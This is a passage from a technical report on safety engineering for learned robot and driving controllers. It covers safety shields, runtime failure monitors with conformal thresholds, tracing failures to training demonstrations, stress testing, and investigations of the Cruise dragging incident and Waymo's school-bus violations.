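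*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids learned generators because they may not cover every real observation. The method splits a scene into separate objects and calculates how each one moves or rotates in the image as the state changes. This gives true bounds on every pixel in simple scenes, such as a pole balancing on a cart. To apply this to a street scene, somebody would have to list every object that might be present and describe how its appearance could change.

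### Shields and readable explanations of them

Engineers calculate a shield from a model of the environment and a safety property, so they don't have to analyse the network whose actions it blocks. In state $s$, the risk of action $a$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s'),$$

where $P$ is the probability of each next state $s'$, and $\text{risk}(s')$ is the probability of an accident if the controller takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

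If the threshold is zero and the system starts in a state with a safe action, the shield guarantees that, in the model, the system will never violate the property. A higher threshold gives a much weaker guarantee than it may seem to, because each risk calculation assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards. Ten actions in a row that each carry a 5% risk would all pass a 7.5% threshold, but together they would cause an accident about 40% of the time.

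Shields are usually large tables, which are about as hard to read as the networks they supervise. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) turns a shield into a hierarchy of decision trees. The top tree sorts states into four categories: safe, where every action is allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action exceeds the threshold; and unsafe, where the system has already violated the property. For a critical or dangerous state, another tree shows which actions the shield allows. To explain why the shield blocked a particular action, a third tree traces how that action could lead to an accident even if the controller chose the safest actions afterwards.

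In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The next tree allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The last tree shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one step and would then hit it even if it braked.

For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the top tree had 57 and the trees for allowed actions averaged 45. The top tree classifies every state correctly, unlike a surrogate that only approximates a network. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and have not yet tested whether people understand the trees. The trees also don't show why the learned controller chose one allowed action over another.

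A shield guarantees only the limits its designers wrote down. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for injections into the retina with similar limits built in. Once the needle's line is fixed, written rules remove any sideways movement the network proposes. In 1,500 test cases the controller never broke a hard safety limit, but it reached the target to within 35 micrometres in only 64% of them. Adding the rules to one existing network did, however, raise the share of procedures it completed from 12% to 90%.

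### Finding what a proof left out

A proof shows that a property holds in a model, but the solver cannot check whether the model is accurate or the property is the right one. Explanations can help engineers check both. Suppose an engineer uses an image generator with fixed daylight to prove that a car stops for pedestrians. In the Check-Up's edited scenes, darkness changed the plans of all six driving policies more than removing a pedestrian did. That result doesn't prove that any of the cars is unsafe at night, but it gives the engineer a good reason to include lighting in the model and repeat the proof.

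Geng and colleagues already use an explanation in this way. They make a heatmap by covering small patches of the camera image, then train their generator to be most accurate where the scores are highest. They also penalize generated images that change the controller's action. With this training, simulated runs of three simple systems differed from the real ones by at most 1% of each variable's range, while the difference for the braking car was 4.5%. However, if either of two objects is enough to make the car brake, the heatmap may miss both, and the generator might reproduce them poorly.

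Counterexamples can also work as explanations. The ACAS Xu collision at the jump from $-180$ to $+180$ degrees suggests giving the network the angle in a form without a jump, such as its sine and cosine. An engineer would then have to rerun the closed-loop analysis to find out whether the repair worked.

### Can proofs reach open-world driving?

The main argument for optimism is that a proof may not have to cover the whole driving network. The barrier function $d - v^2/12$ uses only distance and speed, so an emergency brake based on it could override a network of any size. Bak and Tran also note that their rounding method works for any architecture because it only has to run the network, and they suggest it could be attractive for certification.

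Sceptics can reply that this moves the problem into perception, as it does for readable controllers. If the measured distance is never wrong by more than a metre, the emergency brake can compensate by engaging a metre earlier, but no margin helps if the cameras miss the pedestrian. To rule this out, somebody would have to prove that the cameras detect every pedestrian in every scene the car could encounter, and nobody knows how to describe that set of scenes mathematically.

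The number of cases also grows very quickly as variables are added. The emergency-braking study needed 10,000 cells for two variables. Adding the position and speed of one other road user at the same resolution would give 100 million cells and, at the same average computing time per cell, take about 10 million GPU-hours. Methods that split only the difficult regions would need fewer cells, but a busy junction has many more than four variables. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools still handle only fairly small, simple networks, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

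Even with unlimited computing power, a safety property would be hard to specify. "The car never hits anyone" is false for any car that moves at a useful speed, because someone can always step out too close in front of it. Similarly, Bak and Tran note that no aircraft collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision. A provable property therefore has to include assumptions about how other people behave, and people on the road sometimes violate those assumptions.

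Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to give up some certainty in exchange for methods that work on larger systems. They consider probabilistic guarantees the most feasible option for long tasks in realistic surroundings, even if each guarantee covers only a short period. These guarantees depend on realistic probabilities for what other road users will do, including rare behaviour such as a pedestrian running out from behind a van. Engineers would have to estimate those probabilities from driving data, and recording enough rare events would take a great many miles of driving.

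## Detecting failures in operation and tracing them to training data

Engineers usually can't prove that a learned robot controller will handle every situation, but they can watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the robot can stop or ask a person for help. Engineers then have to find the cause and repair the controller. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tests methods for each of these steps on robots trained by imitation.

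### What a monitor can measure

Most robot policies write no reasons, so a monitor can't compare text with actions, as the one for Alpamayo did. It can instead measure how unfamiliar the scene is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output for scenes from successful runs. The novelty score is the prediction error,

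$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert,$$

where $o$ is the policy's internal encoding of the camera images, $g$ is the random network and $f$ is the predictor. The error is small for familiar scenes and usually larger for others. But robots can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so a monitor that relies on novelty alone tends to raise false alarms.

Another sign of trouble is that a policy's plans keep changing. Many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. In one of Agia's tasks, each plan has 16 movements and the robot carries out four before replanning, so 12 appear in both the old plan and the new one. If the policy correctly predicted what would happen, the two plans should largely agree on those 12.

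Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because a policy may have several good options. If it is equally happy to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two plans drawn at random will disagree half the time. Agia's detector, called STAC, therefore draws up to 256 plans at each step and measures the distance $D$ between the old and new distributions. It adds up these distances over the run:

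$$\eta_t = \sum_{i<t} D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_{i+1}).$$

If half the plans go left both before and after, $D$ is zero. The score also rises when the policy settles on one of several good options, a weakness that Römer and colleagues point out.

A monitor can also use the policy's activations. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that predicts failure from the last layer of a VLA. The network learns from successful and failed runs of some tasks, and the researchers test it on others. In simulation, it gave a failed run of a new task a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best simpler method and 50% for guessing. The calculation adds less than a millisecond per step. The monitor can work even if the policy itself doesn't use the information, as long as the signal reliably accompanies failure.

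Outsiders often cannot access a policy's activations. *ActProbe* (2026) instead predicts failure from the movements the policy outputs, and reports alarms before an observer can see the failure.

### Sentinel, a monitor with two detectors

STAC can't detect a failure when the robot consistently does the wrong thing. For example, a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place may have plans that agree perfectly. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a general vision-language model, which receives a video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model generates and answers questions about what the robot has done, then classifies the run as failing or not. Sentinel reports a failure if either detector raises an alarm.

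When OpenAI's GPT-4o received only the latest image of two robots closing a box, it classified every successful run as a failure. When it received video, it wrongly classified 9% of successful runs as failures.

The table shows the results of four sets of tests. In the erratic failures, the robots typically collided with the box or its lids, while in the smooth ones, they moved steadily but did the wrong thing.

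| Task | Failures caught by STAC | Failures caught by Sentinel | False alarms, STAC | False alarms, Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures (simulated) | 99% | 100% | 6% | 13% |
| Closing a box, smooth failures (simulated) | 65% | 96% | 3% | 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12% | 88% | 7% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical robot) | 80% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

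The two detectors clearly complement each other, but the evidence from the physical robot is limited to 10 failed and 10 successful runs of a single task. Sentinel missed none of the 10 failures, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. It raised one false alarm in the 10 successful runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

Sentinel raised its alarms on the physical robot an average of 9.6 seconds after the start of the run. This figure doesn't measure how much warning it gave before a failure, which would matter more to a person standing beside the robot. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, and the reported alarm times probably leave out this delay because Agia evaluated the detectors on recorded runs. Newer models may be both faster and more accurate.

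Römer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to adding up scores over a run. A failing robot usually continues until the time limit, so its total can be high just because the run is long. Suppose every step adds 1 to the score, successful runs last 20 steps and the threshold is 25. The monitor will flag every failed run at step 25 and never flag a successful one, even though the score doesn't measure how well the robot is doing. When Römer and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores, running totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones.

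This probably doesn't explain all of STAC's success. For boxes with familiar proportions, its alarms came an average of 7.2 seconds into runs that could last 24 seconds. For boxes with altered proportions, the average was 14.7 seconds, so run length may have contributed more there.

### Choosing a threshold from 99 successful runs

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set this threshold using only successful runs, with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

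Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note each run's final score and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They set the threshold $\gamma$ to the 95th lowest. Now the robot completes another successful run of the same kind. There are 100 scores in total, and since nothing distinguishes the new run from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds $\gamma$ only if it takes one of the top five, so

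$$P(\eta_{\text{new}} > \gamma) \le \frac{5}{100} = 5\%.$$

This requires no knowledge of how the scores are distributed or how well they detect failure. The bound also covers the whole run, because STAC's distances are never negative. Its total therefore never falls, and a run that crosses the threshold at any point will still be above it at the end.

In general, for $M$ runs and a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

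$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

Agia had only 10 calibration runs for the physical robot, too few for a 5% bound. The threshold would have to be the 11th lowest of 10 scores, which doesn't exist. A finite threshold with that guarantee requires at least 19 runs. Using the highest of the 10 scores as the threshold would give a bound of 1 in 11, or about 9%. The simulated tasks had 50 calibration runs, enough for a 5% bound.

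The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, the false-alarm rate for a particular set will usually be between 2 and 10%. Agia's results fit this reasonably well. On boxes with familiar proportions, one version of STAC raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs and another in 10%.

The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every failure. On the cloth task, STAC satisfied the same kind of guarantee but caught only 12% of failures. To bound the miss rate in the same way, engineers would need a sample of failed runs that resembled future failures, and they rarely know what those will look like.

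When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. In Agia's test with the chair, half the runs were failures, so most of the alarms were correct.

### False alarms and misses when the scene changes

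The argument about 100 equally likely places assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. A new type of box, different lighting or an update to the policy can break this assumption. One of Agia's comparison detectors measured how far each scene was from those in the calibration runs. It raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs with familiar boxes and in 100% of successful runs with boxes of altered proportions. STAC's false alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%, which is encouraging, but the guarantee did not cover the altered boxes.

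Römer and colleagues try to avoid such false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the recent scenes are unfamiliar and the policy's recent plans are also unusually uncertain. They tested it on three simulated and two physical tasks, including recordings of Agia's chair task, with three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Conformal guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run) |
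|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varies over the run, set for the run as a whole | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varies over the run, set separately at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The threshold without a guarantee caught the most failures, and caught them earliest, but it stopped more than a third of the successful runs. That might be acceptable if a failure could injure someone. The other two thresholds also had false-alarm rates above the 1 to 10% the researchers had set, probably because many of the successful test runs were in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same runs to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, but a strict guarantee would need separate sets.

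Another approach is to include altered scenes in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data of the *SAFE* detector. In tests on a physical robot arm under more strongly altered conditions, including new objects and tasks, the detector's average $F_1$ score with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, rose from 0.41 to 0.54.

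That is a substantial improvement, but an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the test runs were failures. The comparison suggests that the improved detector still missed many failures. It did better with a related model, π0-FAST, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 for the constant alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector may still do badly on kinds of change that nobody thought to include.

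### Finding the demonstrations behind a failure

An alarm doesn't show why the robot failed. For a policy trained by imitation, the cause often lies in the demonstrations. One way to find it is to ask how the robot's performance would change if a particular demonstration were left out of training. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would answer this but would be extremely slow. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining.

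Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss over $n$ demonstrations, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and let $\ell(\xi,\theta)$ be the loss on one demonstration $\xi$. Suppose training gives $\xi$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new optimum, the slopes must cancel:

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\xi,\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how the parameters move:

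$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\xi,\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Removing the demonstration is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. If $J$ measures how well the policy performs, removing $\xi$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\xi,\theta).$$

A toy version of the car at the crossing has one parameter, the distance at which it starts to brake, which training sets to the average of 10 demonstrations. Nine drivers braked at 20 metres and one at 10, so the car brakes at 19. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, $H$ is 1 and the slope for the late driver is $19 - 10 = 9$. The formula predicts that removing this driver would move the braking point by $9/10 = 0.9$ metres, while the true change is 1 metre. If each extra metre raised the share of safe stops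 by 2 percentage points, the predicted improvement would be 1.8 points.

For a real robot, nobody can calculate $\nabla J$ directly, because performance depends on how the world responds. Agia's method, CUPID, estimates it from test runs:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a test run of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if it succeeded and $-1$ if it failed. $\psi$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if training gave more weight to the demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$. A demonstration therefore scores higher if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely, and lower if it makes those in failed runs more likely. Engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add new ones with high scores.

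The scores are rough. Every action in a failed run, even a sensible one, counts against the demonstrations that encouraged it, so the method relies on averaging over many runs. The most obvious way to calculate $\psi$ for Agia's policies also worked poorly, so Agia used a substitute that other researchers had found more accurate. But CUPID only has to rank the demonstrations, which is easier than predicting exact changes. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 test runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Calculating the scores for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy.

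### Three faults on a physical robot arm

Agia tested CUPID on three tasks with a physical robot arm, each with 120 to 160 demonstrations and a different fault in the data. CUPID used 25 test runs of the original policy for each task.

In the first task, the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight, and some demonstrations were sloppy. Curating the data with CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing and adding demonstrations.

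In the second, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin into a space. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. Agia then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but wasn't visible to the camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation, it succeeded in 84 to 88% of runs. A competing method that learns the difference between successful and failed runs couldn't be used, since there were no successes to learn from. CUPID needed only the failures, because it could trace them to the sliding demonstrations.

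The third task contained a spurious correlation, like the dashboard light in the causal confusion example. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. When tested against a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of runs. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and the policy trained on the remaining data succeeded in 84% of runs. With 25 runs per policy, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The competing method seems to have traced the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

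Rules of thumb for what makes a good demonstration did worse on the last two tasks. One that favours predictable movements helped with the rope, but it rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low quality, so the robot kept sliding the bin.

CUPID produces a list of demonstrations without giving a reason. Agia had planted the correlation with the background and so knew what to look for. An engineer with an unfamiliar fault would have to work out what the low-scoring demonstrations had in common, and might get it wrong even if removing those demonstrations helped.

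### Looking for failures before deployment

CUPID needs test runs that reveal the fault. A deliberate search can find many failures earlier than waiting for them in operation. A score for how close each run came to failing helps guide the search. Manganaris and colleagues describe one, called robustness, for properties written in temporal logic. If the property is that a car's distance $d$ from a pedestrian never falls below zero, the robustness of a run is the smallest value of $d$, so a car that stops half a metre short scores 0.5. The search changes the conditions to push the score below zero.

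Random testing doesn't use these near misses. Suppose a robot arm drops a cup only if the lighting is in the darkest tenth of its range, the cup is in the farthest tenth of the table and another object is in the closest tenth of its range. A random test meets all three conditions once in 1,000 runs, so 300 random runs would miss the fault 74% of the time. If each condition on its own makes the grip slightly worse, a search could try ten settings of each factor in turn, keep the worst, and find the failure in about 30 runs. But if the conditions have no effect until all three are present, there are no near misses to guide the search, and it may do no better than chance.

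An unrestricted search may also find failures that would never happen, such as a pedestrian who runs at 60 miles an hour. Adaptive stress testing, a method first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, addresses this by looking for the most probable failure. It chooses a sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure},$$

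where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of each disturbance. The search often uses reinforcement learning, with a second policy that earns reward for making the first one fail. For a robot arm, the second policy could choose the object positions, lighting and wording of the instruction.

The backward search in the ACAS Xu study quickly found collisions that random simulation almost never produced, which shows how much random testing can miss. However, the number of failures found this way is a poor guide to how often they will occur in operation, because the search is designed to find them. Failures found in a simulator may also depend on errors in the simulator, so engineers should try to reproduce them on the physical robot.

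### Repairs and their side effects

Agia's experiments are good evidence that removing or adding demonstrations can fix a known fault, but much weaker evidence that the repair creates no new faults. For example, Agia tested the book-pulling policy only against the white background, so we can't tell whether it became worse against other colours.

The effect of removing data depends on the task. On a simulated task in which a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On a simpler lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On a task with two robot arms, a version of CUPID that also considered the quality of the movements beat the published policy with fewer than a third of the original 300 demonstrations. Engineers therefore can't assume that a data-cleaning method that worked on one robot will help another.

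Ordinary tests can miss the damage caused by removing training data. For example, a version of π0.5 retrained without its recovery data still passed every ordinary trial, although it recovered much more slowly from a failed grasp.

Removing demonstrations also can't teach a skill that the data lacks. The robot learned to pick up the bin because a third of the demonstrations showed how. If every demonstrator had slid it, no selection from the existing data would have helped, and someone would have had to record new demonstrations. CUPID can help choose among new recordings, but it doesn't yet identify what to record.

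Data chosen with one policy may also help train others. Agia fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations chosen with small single-task policies, and its success rate improved on both the rope and the bin. This suggests that π0's much broader earlier training had not taught it to ignore bad demonstrations.

Editing the network's weights directly would avoid retraining, but Agia did not test this, and there is little evidence about how well it works on robots. Jin and colleagues saw side effects when they switched off features in π0.5, which gives some reason for caution. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their edited Pong tree was safe, but nobody can yet run an equivalent check on a large robot policy.

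After a repair, engineers can rerun a fixed set of tests covering everything the robot did well before, along with the runs that failed. The set has to be large to catch rare problems. If a repair introduced a fault that appeared in one run in 50, a test of 25 runs would miss it about 60% of the time.

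## Failures on public roads and what investigators used

Agia knew what was wrong with the robots' training data and could rerun each task as often as needed. After a failure on a public road, investigators depend on what the car recorded, what the company gives them and what other people filmed. Public documents from two American cases show how people looked for the cause. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and in 2025 and 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

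### Twelve seconds in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator. Exponent measured time from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

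| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car's laser scanner (lidar) detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph, while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
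| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A check for malfunctions triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed, and people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. The car had tracked the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with the two colliding. But its planner checked only whether either would cross the car's path, not what might happen if they collided.

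Exponent also wrote that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second limit. When the Nissan struck her, the car was still 2.9 seconds and roughly 23 metres from the point of contact, and Exponent calculated that 6.55 metres was enough to avoid hitting her. The redacted passages may contain the reason.

A human driver would almost certainly not have driven on afterwards, but the car did because of two errors. Its collision detector registered an impact, then used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to infer where the car had been hit. The lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the tracked position was wrong and the software recorded a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The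 car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and drove forward.

A check meant for mechanical and computer faults finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which put the car into a degraded state. No part of the software had recognised the person underneath, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

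### How Exponent found the cause

Exponent's main tool was Webviz, a program Cruise had developed to display recorded sensor data alongside what the software detected, predicted and planned. The investigators went through the incident frame by frame. They also inspected the car, checked its maintenance records, interviewed Cruise's engineers and read the documents specifying how the car should respond to a collision. In describing these methods, they do not mention heatmaps or any study of a network's activations.

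Investigators needed the design documents to separate causes from coincidences. The software had repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. Exponent ruled this out as a cause because Cruise's rules prescribed the same response after hitting a pedestrian as after hitting any other non-vehicle object, so a correct label would have changed nothing. Engineers could answer this counterfactual question by reading the rules, as they could with a decision tree. The same reasoning suggests that a correct map would have kept the car where it was even though the software falsely detected a side impact, but Exponent treats the map as a contributing factor and the false detection as the root cause.

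The case is therefore better evidence about debugging written rules than learned controllers. Exponent describes the part that predicted other road users' movements as a deep learning model, but the response to a collision seems to have followed fixed categories. Redactions cover much of the description of perception and planning, so the public can't tell how much a trained network contributed to the wrong position.

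Exponent was also not fully independent of Cruise, which paid for the analysis and supplied the data, the documents and the viewing tool. Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise said the findings agreed with its own internal analysis. The unredacted passages describe no test in which the engineers corrected the woman's position or the map and reran the software, which would have been the most direct check of the diagnosis.

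Cruise changed the software and filed a recall in November 2023. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so there is no record of how well the repair worked in driverless service.

A company can have the evidence without regulators learning what it shows. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its dealings with officials, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day. Employees planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and did not point out the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

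Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but it interviewed only Cruise's side. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that General Motors was also a client of the firm and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about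 two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

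Waymo's monitoring had detected one such event on September 22, but its engineers identified the fault only in October, while analysing a rise in cars passing school buses. They installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the timing is fairly weak evidence for it. Waymo observed the behaviour only after the August release, but that release reached most cars in mid-September, soon after schools had reopened, when encounters with buses would have become more frequent anyway. Running the same recorded encounters through the old and new software would separate the two explanations. Waymo may well have done this, but it told NHTSA only that it had validated the correction. It did not say whether the changed prediction method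 was a neural network. The corrected release also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so it would be hard to tell which change had affected the number of later incidents.

Local officials in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were using school buses. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) noted that the city's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The company was more cautious after its construction-zone incidents in 2026, and restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes (NHTSA, 2026).

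### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

By mid-January 2026, the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One, on January 12, had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

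An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

Even a perfect repair of the prediction method might not have prevented this. From the outside, the car did what the recalled cars had done, so an engineer with only the video might have concluded that the repair had failed. The record of the question and answer points to the assistant's mistake much more directly than an analysis of the driving network could. It does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly or why the software needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

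### What the 2026 recall query can show

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether Waymo's correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts at nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

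Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, describes this as Waymo's own claim, which the blog could not check. The post adds that a query can lead to a new or wider recall but is not a finding that the correction failed.

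The word "majority" is not enough to judge how well the correction worked, because the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it. Suppose NHTSA had identified 25 incidents, 10 in the nine weeks between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and 15 afterwards. If the 15 were spread evenly over the next 36 school weeks, the rate fell from 1.1 a week to 0.4, and the correction probably helped a good deal. If all 15 happened by the end of March, in about 15 school weeks, the rate was 1.0 a week, hardly better than before.

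NHTSA has marked the real totals as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation. A proper comparison would also require knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses, which NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025. Citation counts miss incidents that neither the police nor a bus camera caught. Waymo's first known event, for example, did not lead to a citation.

### Logs, replay and model explanations

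In both cases, investigators could read the software's intermediate results. Cruise's logs recorded the woman's estimated position and the side of the supposed impact, and Waymo's engineers could evidently tell that a car's software had assessed the car as being in a bus's way. These quantities have names because engineers divided the software into parts that pass information to one another. A single network that turns camera images into steering would leave a log of its inputs, its outputs and many unnamed activations. Investigators would then need probes, patching or stated reasons, which are less reliable than a recorded value.

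Even where a system has named parts, replaying a log shows only what happened. To test a suspected cause, engineers have to change something, such as the scene, and run the software again. This works well for a single decision. But if the car in the rerun brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer match its position, and a simulator has to generate new ones. The result then depends partly on how realistic the simulator is and how it models other people's reactions.

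Model explanations could be most useful for questions the log can't answer. Exponent's replay showed that the estimate of the woman's position was wrong and that the lidar's view of her was mostly blocked. If a trained network produced that estimate, its developers would want to know whether it had relied too heavily on her visible leg, and whether training on more examples of people lying near the bumper would help. A heatmap could suggest an answer, and developers could test it by moving the leg in a simulated scan. Cruise's and Waymo's engineers may use such methods internally, but neither company's public account mentions them, so these cases can't show whether the methods would have helped find the causes faster.

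### Duties to record, report and explain

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes, including any in which a car strikes a pedestrian. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on January 28 (NHTSA, 2026). In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports under the order did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

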